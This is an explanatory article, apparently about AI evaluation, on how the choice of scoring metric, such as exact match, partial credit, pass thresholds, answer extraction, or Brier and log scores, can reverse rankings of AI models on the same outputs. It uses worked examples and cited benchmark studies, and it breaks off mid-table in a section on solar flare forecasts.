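# How the choice of scoring metric can reverse comparisons between AI models

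## What does a scoring metric do, and how can it change the winner?

People usually compare AI models by giving them the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and scoring their answers. The scoring metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into one number, such as the share of questions answered correctly. A leaderboard ranks models by that number.

Most benchmarks allow more than one reasonable metric, and two people who score the same answers with different metrics can name different models as the better one. In such a reversal, model A beats model B under one metric and loses to it under another. The clearest cases use frozen outputs, which are answers that researchers store once and then rescore, so that only the metric changes.

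### From raw output to leaderboard

To place a language model on a leaderboard, somebody has to extract the answers from the text it produces, score them, average the scores over the test and rank the models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, writes the score as a chain of functions for generation, then extraction and scoring, then aggregation. Separating the steps lets the audit hold the generated responses fixed and change only the rule for extracting and scoring answers.

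The rule used to extract the final answer from a model's response can change its score a lot. A model that has correctly worked out the answer 18 may write "18", "$18", "18.0" or a whole sentence with the number at the end. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction rules to the same stored responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37% correct. Accepting only a number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

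When several models are compared, extracting the answer from each reply can also change which model scores highest. In *AuditKIT*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 100 short texts by sentiment. They first compared each full reply with the correct label, then added a pattern that extracted the label from the reply before the comparison.

| Model | Without extraction | With extraction |
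|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 91% |

Changing the scoring metric moved the lead from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-14B and raised the last-place model's score by 33 points, even though the outputs were the same.

A correct answer in the wrong format should perhaps count as wrong if another program has to read the output, but it is hard to see why it should if the aim is to find out how good a model is at mathematics. Hugging Face expected models on its Open LLM Leaderboard to end their mathematics answers with one particular sentence. Its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when the company replaced the answer checker and re-evaluated all 3,751 models, mathematics scores rose by 4.66 points on average. The DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models typically put their answers in a box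 that the old checker could not read. The mathematics top 20 changed thoroughly, but the top four of the overall leaderboard kept their places.

A broken extractor can still leave the ranking almost unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counted every failed extraction as a wrong answer, including 97.99% of one model's Korean replies. It later improved the procedure until every model's failure rate was below 15%. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

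Someone must decide how much credit each answer earns, and then how to average the scores, above all how to weight them. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, one of them, a test of factual knowledge, counts twice, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination (confidently stating something false). If those two weights were swapped, a cautious model would gain on one that guesses more, even though neither had changed an answer.

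Some leaderboards average ranks or head-to-head results instead of scores. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) adds an imaginary model to one of these, TabArena, and places it sixth on every dataset. That model can come first overall, both by average rank and by Elo, a rating computed from pairwise wins. This is because each of its rivals does very well on some datasets but badly on others, while the imaginary model never does badly. Whether it should rank first depends on whether the user needs one dependable model for everything or the best one for a particular job.

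Ranking models requires knowing which direction of a metric is better. A high score is good for accuracy but bad for error rate, so a table that mixes the two can rank the wrong model first. The software of Arora and colleagues therefore rejects any metric whose author has not declared whether higher or lower is better.

### The main kinds of metric

Under exact match, an item scores 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the correct sum is 3802, the answer 3812 earns nothing. GDP.pdf, a test of professional questions about long documents, applies the same principle to much longer tasks. It has 100 tasks and 1,275 grading criteria, and a response passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added the test to its index in September, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks. With about 13 criteria per task, even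 a model that had a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would pass only about a third of the tasks.

Partial credit scores an item by the share of its parts that are right. If the correct answer is 3802, a model that writes 3812 earns 0.75 because three of the four digits match. The score also depends on how the parts are counted. If a model drops a digit and writes 382, comparing the digits position by position gives 0.5, because only the first two match. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) instead counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer. 382 needs only one insertion, so it scores 0.75.

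A threshold metric turns a graded quantity into pass or fail at a cut-off. For example, a four-digit answer might pass if at least three digits are right. Exact match is a threshold metric that passes only fully correct answers. A continuous metric changes gradually as the underlying quantity changes. In multiple-choice tests, a model assigns a probability to each option. One common scoring rule, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) call multiple choice grade in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that puts 51% on the correct one scores 1 and a model that puts 49% on it scores 0, while a continuous metric would give them nearly equal scores.

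Models can also attach a stated probability to an answer or forecast, such as "70% likely to be correct". Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the model is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. A well-calibrated model can still get most answers wrong, and an accurate model can state probabilities that are far too high. The Brier score, a common way to score stated probabilities, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

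Finally, a model may abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by replying that it does not know who won an obscure election. Plain accuracy gives an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can never lower a model's score. If the metric deducts a point for each wrong answer, a model that abstains can outscore one that guesses.

### One set of answers, two winners

Suppose two models each answer the same three sums.

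| Sum | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2417 + 1385 | 3802 | 3802 | 3802 |
| 4260 + 3974 | 8234 | 8234 | 8244 |
| 1508 + 4159 | 5667 | 4178 | 5657 |
| Exact match | | 67% | 33% |
| Digits right | | 67% | 83% |

Models A and B each answer the same three sums, and the correct answers have 12 digits in total. Model A gets two sums fully right and every digit of the third wrong, so it scores 2 out of 3 by exact match and gets 8 of the 12 digits right. Model B gets one sum fully right and misses a single digit in each of the others, so it scores 1 out of 3 by exact match but gets 10 of the 12 digits right. Switching from exact match to digit accuracy changes the winner from A to B, even though their answers stay the same.

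Model A's mistakes are all in one answer, while model B's are spread over two. Under exact match, B loses two points for two small slips and A loses one for a complete failure. When each digit is scored separately, A loses four points and B loses two. With a threshold metric, the winner depends on the threshold. If three correct digits are enough to pass, B passes all three sums and A passes two, but if all four must be correct, A is ahead again.

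Other metrics capture differences that neither column of percentages shows. Relative error is the size of the mistake as a share of the correct answer. A's average is about 8.8% and B's is about 0.1%, so B wins easily. But B happened to miss the tens digits. If it had written 9234 and 6667, missing the thousands digits instead, it would still have 83% of the digits right, but its average relative error would be about 9.9% and A would win. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* notes that relative error favours accuracy in the leading digits.

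Which model is better at addition depends on the purpose. For filling in invoices, where one wrong digit makes the payment wrong, exact match is the natural metric and A is the better model. Someone deciding which model to train further might care more that B nearly has the method.

The same thing happens in real research. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) compares models that predict how a chemical compound changes gene activity in a cell. The researchers did not yet have the official scoring weights for the contest they were working on, so they used a reasonable substitute and concluded that a simple linear model was the one to beat. When they obtained the official weights, which count mainly the genes that a compound affects, the ranking almost completely reversed. They regard neither metric as wrong, since each measures something different.

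### Reversed rankings, changed trends and ties

In the three sums, the metric changed the order of two models. A metric can also leave the order alone but change how progress looks. Say that a small, a medium and a large model get 50%, 70% and 90% of digits right. If errors on each digit are independent, their exact match scores on four-digit answers are about 6%, 24% and 66%. The models rank the same under both metrics, but the digit scores rise in equal steps, while the exact match scores start near zero and then rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this effect explains many "emergent abilities", which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that conclusion.

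Some differences are too small to establish an order. In the sentiment test above, the gap between 93% and 96% on 100 texts is three texts, and Arora and colleagues report that the differences after extraction were not statistically significant. The ranking reversed, but the evidence does not show which model is better. The same caution applies at the top of public leaderboards. In the October version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57, a one-point gap that may or may not reflect a real difference.

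A ranking may also change because the tests have changed. On September 3, 2026, according to Willison (2026), Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 61, behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day Artificial Analysis revised the index, adding two tests, dropping one and changing the weights, and Astra came second overall, ahead of every Meta model. The reversal can't be attributed to the metric alone, because the models had faced new tasks and the outputs being scored were no longer the same. In a smaller revision a month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed on top.

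### Who relies on these comparisons

Companies use benchmark results to choose models, and developers use them to judge whether a new version is good enough to release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists procurers, developers and evaluators of AI systems among the readers of its statistical work on benchmarks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that regulators are putting more weight on independent testing before deployment. Yet consistent practices for such evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

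The choice of metric has already caused a public dispute in South Korea. In August 2026, the government eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies from its contest to develop a national AI model, although Motif's model had the highest benchmark score of the four left in the running. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. But benchmarks made up only 40 of the 100 points in the government's evaluation. Experts awarded 35 and users 25, and they may well have seen weaknesses that the index does not test, so this is not a case of a ranking reversing when the same outputs are scored differently.

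One of Motif's complaints, however, was purely about scoring. The ministry converted the index into a component worth 25 points, which shrank Motif's 16-point lead over LG to about four points. A proportional conversion has this effect, since a quarter of 16 is 4. Motif was still ahead on the index, but the expert and user scores could easily outweigh that lead.

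## When do exact match and partial credit pick different winners?

Exact match and partial credit can disagree about two models only if one model gives more perfect answers and the other gives more answers that reach some lower score. In the three sums above, model A had more perfect answers, but model B had no really bad ones. A simple graph shows whether this is true of any two models, and it also works for pass marks.

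### Crossing curves

If each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of its digits that are right, we can plot the share of answers that score at least t for every cut-off t from 0 to 1. The curve starts at 100%, because every answer scores at least 0, and never rises as t increases. Exact match is the curve's height at t = 1, the pass rate for a pass mark of 0.8 is its height at t = 0.8, and mean partial credit is the area under the whole curve.

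A's answers score 1, 1 and 0 on the three sums, and B's score 1, 0.75 and 0.75, so each curve is flat except for at most one step.

| Cut-off t | Share of A's answers that reach it | Share of B's answers that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.75 | 67% | 100% |
| Above 0.75, up to 1 | 67% | 33% |

The curves cross at 0.75. Beyond that point A's curve is higher, so A wins by exact match. B wins when scored by digit, because the area under its curve is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.83, compared with 0.67 for A.

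Giving every digit equal credit is itself a choice. An accountant might think three right digits are worth very little without the fourth. Let w₁ be the credit for one right digit, w₂ the extra credit for a second, and so on, where no credit is negative and the four add up to 1. If S(t) is the height of a model's curve at t, its average score is

w₁S(¼) + w₂S(½) + w₃S(¾) + w₄S(1).

A scores 2/3 whatever the weights, and B scores 1 − (2/3)w₄, where w₄ is the share of credit given for going from three right digits to four. B therefore wins if w₄ is less than 1/2, and A wins if it is more. Digit accuracy sets w₄ to 1/4, so B wins, while exact match sets it to 1, so A wins.

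The same formula gives the general rule. If one model's curve is nowhere below the other's, each term in its sum is at least as large as the matching term for the other model, so no choice of weights can put the other model ahead. This holds for every rescaling of s that never gives a better answer a lower score, which includes all pass marks. If the curves cross, each model wins under a metric that puts all the weight on a cut-off where its curve is higher. Two particular metrics may still pick the same winner, but some other metric in the family will pick the other model.

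School testing has the same problem. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, rescaled American children's reading scores without changing the children's ranking. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap between black and white children in one large survey, and greatly reduced that growth in the early school years in another.

Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. Because real curves may cross only slightly, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) measures how far each pair of models departs from dominance and ranks first the model that departs least across its comparisons with all the others. It also uses a weaker test, second-order dominance, which can settle the order for anyone who values each further step in quality no more than the one before. Under that assumption, the fourth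 digit earns at most a quarter of the credit, so B passes the test against A. But the accountant would reject that assumption and still prefer A.

This does not apply to metrics that start from different item scores. Suppose the correct answer is "George Washington", one model writes "Washington, George" and another writes "George Washingtom". Counting shared words ranks the first answer higher because both words match, while counting the letters that need changing ranks the second higher because only one letter is wrong. No rescaling can turn one score into the other, since they rank the answers differently, so a model that dominates under one score may not dominate under the other.

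### Correct answers that string matching rejects

Changing how each answer was scored caused a well-documented reversal. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected answers from 12 systems to 301 factual questions. Ten of the systems looked up passages in Wikipedia and mostly gave short answers. The other two were the same model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, answering from memory, once with 64 example questions and answers in its prompt and once with none.

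Exact match accepted an answer only if it matched an entry on a list of reference answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. For a question about Beijing's former name, the list had "Peking", so "Jicheng", which is also right, scored 0. Two of the researchers then judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written them, and a third person settled their 202 disagreements.

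| System | Exact match | Word overlap | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR², a search-based system | 53.2% | 62.6% | 73.1% |
| DPR, a search-based system | 45.9% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT with examples | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| InstructGPT without examples | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% |

InstructGPT with examples rose from eleventh place to first. Its lead over EMDR² is about eight questions, which could easily be chance. But InstructGPT also went from about 36 questions behind DPR to about 51 ahead, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

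Partial credit did not fix the problem. The word-overlap score (F1) combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, so extra words lower the score of a correct answer. If the reference is "1995", the answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" earns only 0.25, because six of its seven counted words are not in the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues compared each metric's ranking of the models with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1.

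String matching had rejected 493 answers that the human judges accepted, mostly for reasons that had little to do with knowledge. About half of these answers meant the same as a reference answer in other words. Another 15% differed from the reference in how specific they were, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". About 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong.

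Two automatic judges came closer to the human ranking, but exact match, human judgement and the two judges each gave a different winner for the same stored answers. BEM, a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers, put a search-based system called FiD-KD first. When the researchers used InstructGPT as the judge, its own version without examples in the prompt came first. That version wrote long answers. The researchers marked 86 of them wrong and found unsupported claims in 47 of those, but InstructGPT marked 30 of the 47 as correct.

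String matching distorts rankings less when its mistakes affect all systems equally. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the test on older questions whose reference answers were patterns, which allow for variations in wording. Among the seven modern systems they tested on these questions, only the two versions of InstructGPT changed places. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found a similar contrast with five systems on two sets of questions. On one set, human judges raised the systems' scores by 5 to 20 points. The two best systems, ChatGPT-4 and BingChat, swapped places, and the last-place system moved up to third. On the other set, no score rose by more than five points, and all five systems kept their ranks.

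### Full completion in agent and rubric benchmarks

Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Their output may be a travel plan or a spreadsheet, so there is often no reference string to match. Benchmark designers usually write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another model check the output against it. They can then score an agent by the number of tasks it completed or by the average credit it earned.

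*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 that is suitable for a full day's backpacking. GPT-5.4 scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, and a weighted average turns these scores into a percentage. A task passes if it reaches 85% and no part scores below 3. Dropping the second condition adds only five passes in 1,463 runs, so the pass rates at the five cut-offs reported are very nearly points on each system's curve. The table shows four of the systems, each of which combines a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools.

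| System | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 11.7 |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.8 | 74.0 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Luna | 62.3 | 46.8 | 29.9 | 14.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen Code with GPT-6 Sol | 51.9 | 44.2 | 32.5 | 20.8 | 10.4 |

Codex with GPT-6 Luna is ahead of Qwen Code with GPT-6 Sol at the two lowest cut-offs and behind it at the other three. Among the 19 systems on the main leaderboard, the Codex system ranks eighth by mean score and the Qwen Code system seventeenth, but by pass rate at 85%, the Qwen Code system ranks eighth and the Codex system tenth. The Qwen Code system produces more high-scoring results, but its low mean suggests that it also fails badly on many tasks. Some of those failures may be missing or malformed output files, which score zero.

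The curves clearly cross in the table, but it is less certain that the systems themselves differ in this way. The gap is eight tasks out of 77 at the 75% cut-off and only two at 85%. The systems also differ in harness and amount of reasoning, so this is not purely a comparison of models. The curves still cross when both harnesses use GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Codex passes 55 tasks to Qwen Code's 40 at the 75% cut-off, but 22 to Qwen Code's 25 at 85%.

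Even first place depends on the cut-off. Opus 5.5 passes three more tasks than Fable 5.1 at 75%, the two tie at 85% and 90%, and Fable passes three more at 95%. Both pass more tasks than GPT-6 Luna in Codex at all five cut-offs. The overall order is also fairly stable. The rank correlation between mean score and pass rate is 0.90 at the 85% cut-off, though it drops to 0.75 at 95%, where only about 7% of runs pass.

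*EverydayBench* is unusual in publishing several points on the curve. Most benchmarks with two scores give only the area under the curve and its height at one point, which may reveal a reversal but cannot prove dominance. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, reports mean reward and full passes for 200 attempts per model in each of two settings. In the multi-turn setting, Opus had the most full passes, but Gemini had the higher mean reward, 0.571 to 0.566, when Opus was also the judge. Over 200 attempts, that lead equals the reward for one perfect attempt, and the benchmark's own analysis found the multi-turn differences inconclusive.

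A stricter score sometimes changes the gaps between models without changing their order. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) scored three models on 615 questions from business school cases, both by the share of criteria each answer met and by whether it met all of them.

| Model | Partial credit | All criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
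| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The gap between the first and last models grows from 6.8 points under partial credit to 17.6 under exact match. Simple arithmetic explains nearly all of this growth. If every question had between five and six criteria, and a model met each one independently at its partial-credit rate, the three models would fully answer about 50%, 46% and 32% of the questions. The models therefore seem to distribute their misses across questions in similar ways, so the one with the fewest misses overall also fully answers the most questions. In the example with three sums, the two models distributed their misses differently, which made a reversal possible.

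Some benchmarks score an agent's final answer and its work separately. *scBench-Long* (2026) asks agents to carry out long analyses of single-cell biology data. A program checks the final answer, while model judges apply a rubric to the record of the agent's work. Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher mean rubric score in a harness called PI than in Claude Code, but it reached the right answer more often in Claude Code. In a related test, *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the best at reaching correct answers but had a mean rubric score of only 46.5%. The paper interprets this mismatch as a sign that either the rubrics or the supposedly correct answers were brittle. These cases differ from crossing curves because the two scores measure different things, so an agent can work in a way that the judges like and still get the wrong answer.

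### A pass mark of 80 in translation

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) shows how to check whether a ranking depends on the pass mark. In this benchmark, 22 models translated 200 English texts through chains of four other languages and back into English. One chain runs through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. There were eight chains, so each model produced 1,600 final texts.

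A judge model compared each translation with the original and took off 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A translation that scores 80 or more counts as usable, and the main ranking uses the share of texts that reach that score. Skorobogat and colleagues then ranked the models again by their raw mean scores to see whether the cut-off had affected the result.

Pass rate and mean score ranked the models in mostly the same order. Gemini 3 Flash came first on both, with 86.7% of texts passing and a mean score of 86.7. The same three models filled the last three places. Across all 22 models, the rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.96. Second and third place swapped, however. Gemma-4-31B led Qwen3.5-397B by 71.9% to 71.3% on pass rate but trailed it by 74.2 to 76.2 on mean score.

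Skorobogat and colleagues say that models in the middle of the table typically moved one or two places. A few moved further. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons before it answers, fell from ninth to fourteenth, and the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rose from twelfth to seventh.

| Thinking version of | Texts at 80 or more | Mean score | Mean score, African chain |
|---|---|---|---|
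| Qwen3-235B | 53.2% | 53.0 | −35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 51.4% | 61.5 | 29.6 |

Much of the difference comes from the last column, the African chain, which goes through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. Both models fail on it most of the time. Under the pass mark, a bad translation and a hopeless one both count as failures. The raw score keeps falling with each critical error and can go below zero, so it separates a model that loses part of the meaning from one that loses almost all of it. The pass mark works for choosing the best translator here, but it leaves out most of the useful information when comparing two weaker models on languages they barely handle.

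### What is an unfinished task worth?

Pass/fail scoring can hide large differences even between strong models. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, give the example of ALE-Bench, where agents compete for the best score on contest problems. Its top ten agents have different contest scores, but they tie if the test is whether they beat the median human. In a re-run of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass/fail results differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests did not check. A harder pass mark would separate such models only until they all cleared it, so Dong and colleagues want graded credit.

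Partial credit is also useful to developers because it can show progress that a strict score misses. *ClawForge* (2026), a test of command-line agents, computes a strict score and a partial score from the same checks. If one agent fails every task at the last step and another fails every task at the first, both get a strict score of zero. Someone trying to improve the first agent could work for months without seeing that score change.

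Partial credit can be very easy to earn. In *scBench-Long*, all but two of 1,068 runs earned some rubric credit, but only 11.7% reached the right final answer. Even among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, fewer than half got the answer right. A well-conducted analysis that reaches the wrong answer is of little use to a biologist who needs the right one, except perhaps as a hint about where to look.

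Under partial credit, an empty response would earn points on some rubrics. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of work on professional spreadsheets, includes criteria that each forbid a particular mistake, and an empty response meets all of them. The benchmark ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion, and every task has at least one criterion that requires content, so an empty response can't pass. In 39 of its 70 tasks, the model must also find every item in a set and include nothing extra. Strict scoring makes sense for this kind of work because one missing row can make every total that depends on it wrong.

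Exact match makes less sense for an essay. Patel and colleagues think partial credit is often the more faithful measure on open-ended questions, where a response can leave out one expected point and still be good. Their strict score gives such a response the same mark as a blank page. They keep it as a cautious check on completeness, which seems reasonable when the partial scores are already close to 90%.

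*Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), which tests agents on 105 workflows, ranks models first by the share of tasks on which they reach a completion score of 0.80, and then by mean completion. Its designers chose this order because usually finishing a job is different from often getting part of the way. Partial credit only breaks ties, so it cannot lift a model above one that passes more tasks. The choice of 0.80 can still affect the ranking if two models would swap places at a slightly different threshold.

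Partial credit can also include an exact-match rule. *EverydayBench* gives an output 0 on every part if it violates the required format, however good its content. An output in the right format that misses every requirement scores 1 out of 5 on every part, or 20%. A valid file with nothing useful in it therefore beats an excellent plan with one field missing. Among six low-cost systems, 7.1% of runs delivered no valid file, compared with 0.3% for four of the strongest systems. If the low-cost runs would otherwise have earned 60% on average, the rule lowers those systems' mean score by about four points. Some of that loss is fair, because in some of these runs the agent stopped without writing a file. The rest penalizes formatting errors, almost entirely in the cheaper systems.

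## Why can the more accurate model have the worse Brier score?

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, while the Brier score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. A model that is right more often can therefore have the worse Brier score if it assigns far too high a probability to its wrong answers.

Suppose two models forecast whether it will rain on each of many days. Model A picks the right outcome on 80% of the days and always gives its pick a probability of 99%. Model B picks the right outcome on 75% of the days and always gives its pick 75%. In symbols, the Brier score is the average of (x − y)², where x is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and the two models score

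A: 0.80 × 0.01² + 0.20 × 0.99² = 0.196

B: 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.188

A is five points more accurate, but B has the better Brier score. Nearly all of A's Brier score comes from the days it was wrong, each of which adds almost the maximum penalty of 1.

If a model is right with frequency a and always gives its pick the probability q, its Brier score is

a(1 − a) + (q − a)².

The first term is the score the model would get if it stated its true success rate, and the second is the penalty for misstating it. For A the terms are 0.160 and 0.036, and for B they are 0.188 and 0. A's better picks lower its score by 0.028 relative to B's, but its overconfidence adds 0.036. A would have had the better score with any stated probability from 64% to 96%, so a developer could put it ahead by replacing "99%" with "80%" everywhere, without changing any picks. A is probably the better choice for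 someone who can correct the probabilities, but B may be better for someone who has to use them as stated.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but reports x, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is smallest when x equals p.

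Some reasonable-looking metrics are not proper. Suppose the score were the distance between x and y, without the square. A forecaster who believes a pick has a 75% chance would expect a score of 0.375 from saying so, but only 0.25 from saying 100%. This metric encourages people to exaggerate their confidence, and it puts A ahead of B by 0.206 to 0.375.

The other common proper score is the log score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better. If it rains, a forecast of 75% scores 0.29 and a forecast of 1% scores 4.61. B beats A by much more on this score, 0.56 to 0.93.

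*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains that accuracy is also proper, but in a weaker sense. Forecasters can't improve their expected accuracy by misreporting, but saying 99% when they believe 51% doesn't reduce it either, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. A's overconfidence therefore doesn't lower its accuracy.

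### One score for every decision

People usually want a probability to help them decide something. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) gives the example of a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. One way to score a forecast is to measure the losses that result from such decisions.

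Let θ be the probability threshold above which someone acts. Suppose the penalty is 2θ for acting when the event does not happen, and 2(1 − θ) for failing to act when it does. If the event has probability p, the average penalty is 2θ(1 − p) for acting and 2(1 − θ)p for not acting. Acting therefore has the lower average penalty exactly when p is greater than θ, so θ is the right threshold for these penalties. For the fireworks, the penalties are 1.2 for a needless cancellation and 0.8 for a storm during the show, so a threshold of 60% makes sense if the city considers the needless cancellation one and a half times as bad.

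Statisticians call the average loss at one threshold an elementary score. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of elementary scores, a result that Schervish studied in 1989. Proper scores therefore differ only in how much weight they put on each threshold.

| Metric | Weight on each decision threshold θ |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | All of it at 50% |
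| Brier score | The same at every threshold |
| Log score | Proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so largest near 0% and 100% |

At a threshold of 50%, either kind of mistake carries a penalty of 1, so the average penalty is the share of forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, which is the error rate, or 1 minus accuracy.

The Brier score is the total loss over all thresholds. Suppose the forecast is x and it rains. Everyone with a threshold θ above x fails to act and loses 2(1 − θ), and adding up these losses from θ = x to 1 gives (1 − x)². If it stays dry, everyone with a threshold below x acts needlessly and loses 2θ, and adding up these losses from θ = 0 to x gives x². Both totals equal the Brier score, (x − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry.

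For the log score, the weight is 1/(2θ(1 − θ)). If it rains, the loss 2(1 − θ) times this weight is 1/θ. Adding that up over thresholds from x to 1 gives −ln x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. A threshold of 1% or 99% gets about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%.

### Murphy diagrams

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended this result to forecasts of quantities such as inflation and wind speed. They also proposed the Murphy diagram, which plots a forecaster's elementary score at every threshold. A lower curve is better. With the costs above, the curve's height at 50% is the error rate and the area under it is the Brier score.

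To draw the curves for A and B, we assume that it rains on half of the days and that each model is right as often when it picks rain as when it picks dry weather. A's forecast probability of rain is then always 99% or 1%, and B's is always 75% or 25%.

| Decision threshold | A's average cost | B's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
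| 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The curves cross at 20% and 80%. B is more useful to someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10%. This person would take it every day using B's forecasts, which is unnecessary half the time but only a minor inconvenience. Using A's forecasts, they would leave it at home whenever the forecast is 1%, and it rains on one in five of those days. A is the better choice for someone who only wants to know which outcome is more likely.

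As with the curves for partial credit, proper scores can rank two models differently if the models' curves cross, but not if one model dominates the other. To check this on real data, it is enough to compare the curves at and just below each probability that either model stated.

Dominance can be rare. Ehm and colleagues used artificial data that imitated a public forecasting survey to draw the curves of ten forecasters, who each gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs, so in the remaining 42 the winner depends on the choice of proper score. With only 21 events, though, many of these curves could have crossed by chance.

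### When the Brier and log scores disagree

B had better Brier and log scores than A, but the two metrics can also rank models differently. Suppose C and D each forecast 100 events, all of which happen. C gives 99 of them a probability of 0.99 and the last one a probability of one in a million. D gives every event a probability of 0.89.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
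| C | 0.010 | 0.148 | 99% |
| D | 0.012 | 0.117 | 100% |

C wins on the Brier score, while D wins on the log score and on accuracy. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, so C's terrible forecast adds at most 0.01 to its average, and D's slight caution on every event adds more than that to D's. Under the log score, the penalty for the terrible forecast alone is 13.8. If C had given that event 1% instead, it would have won on both scores. C loses on the log score only if the probability it gave that event is below about one in 42,500, and lowering the probability from 1% to that level hardly changes its Brier score.

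The same kind of reversal has also occurred in real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of forecasts from 2016 and 2017 of whether the Sun would produce a flare of at least a certain size the next day.

| Source of forecast | Brier score | Log score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency | 0.144 | 0.449 | 20.5% |
| SIDC, in Belgium | 0.172 | 0.515 | 26.3% |
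| ASSA, in South Korea | 0.184 | Infinite | 27.3% |
| MCSTAT, in Ireland | 0.193 | 0.587 | 27.5% |

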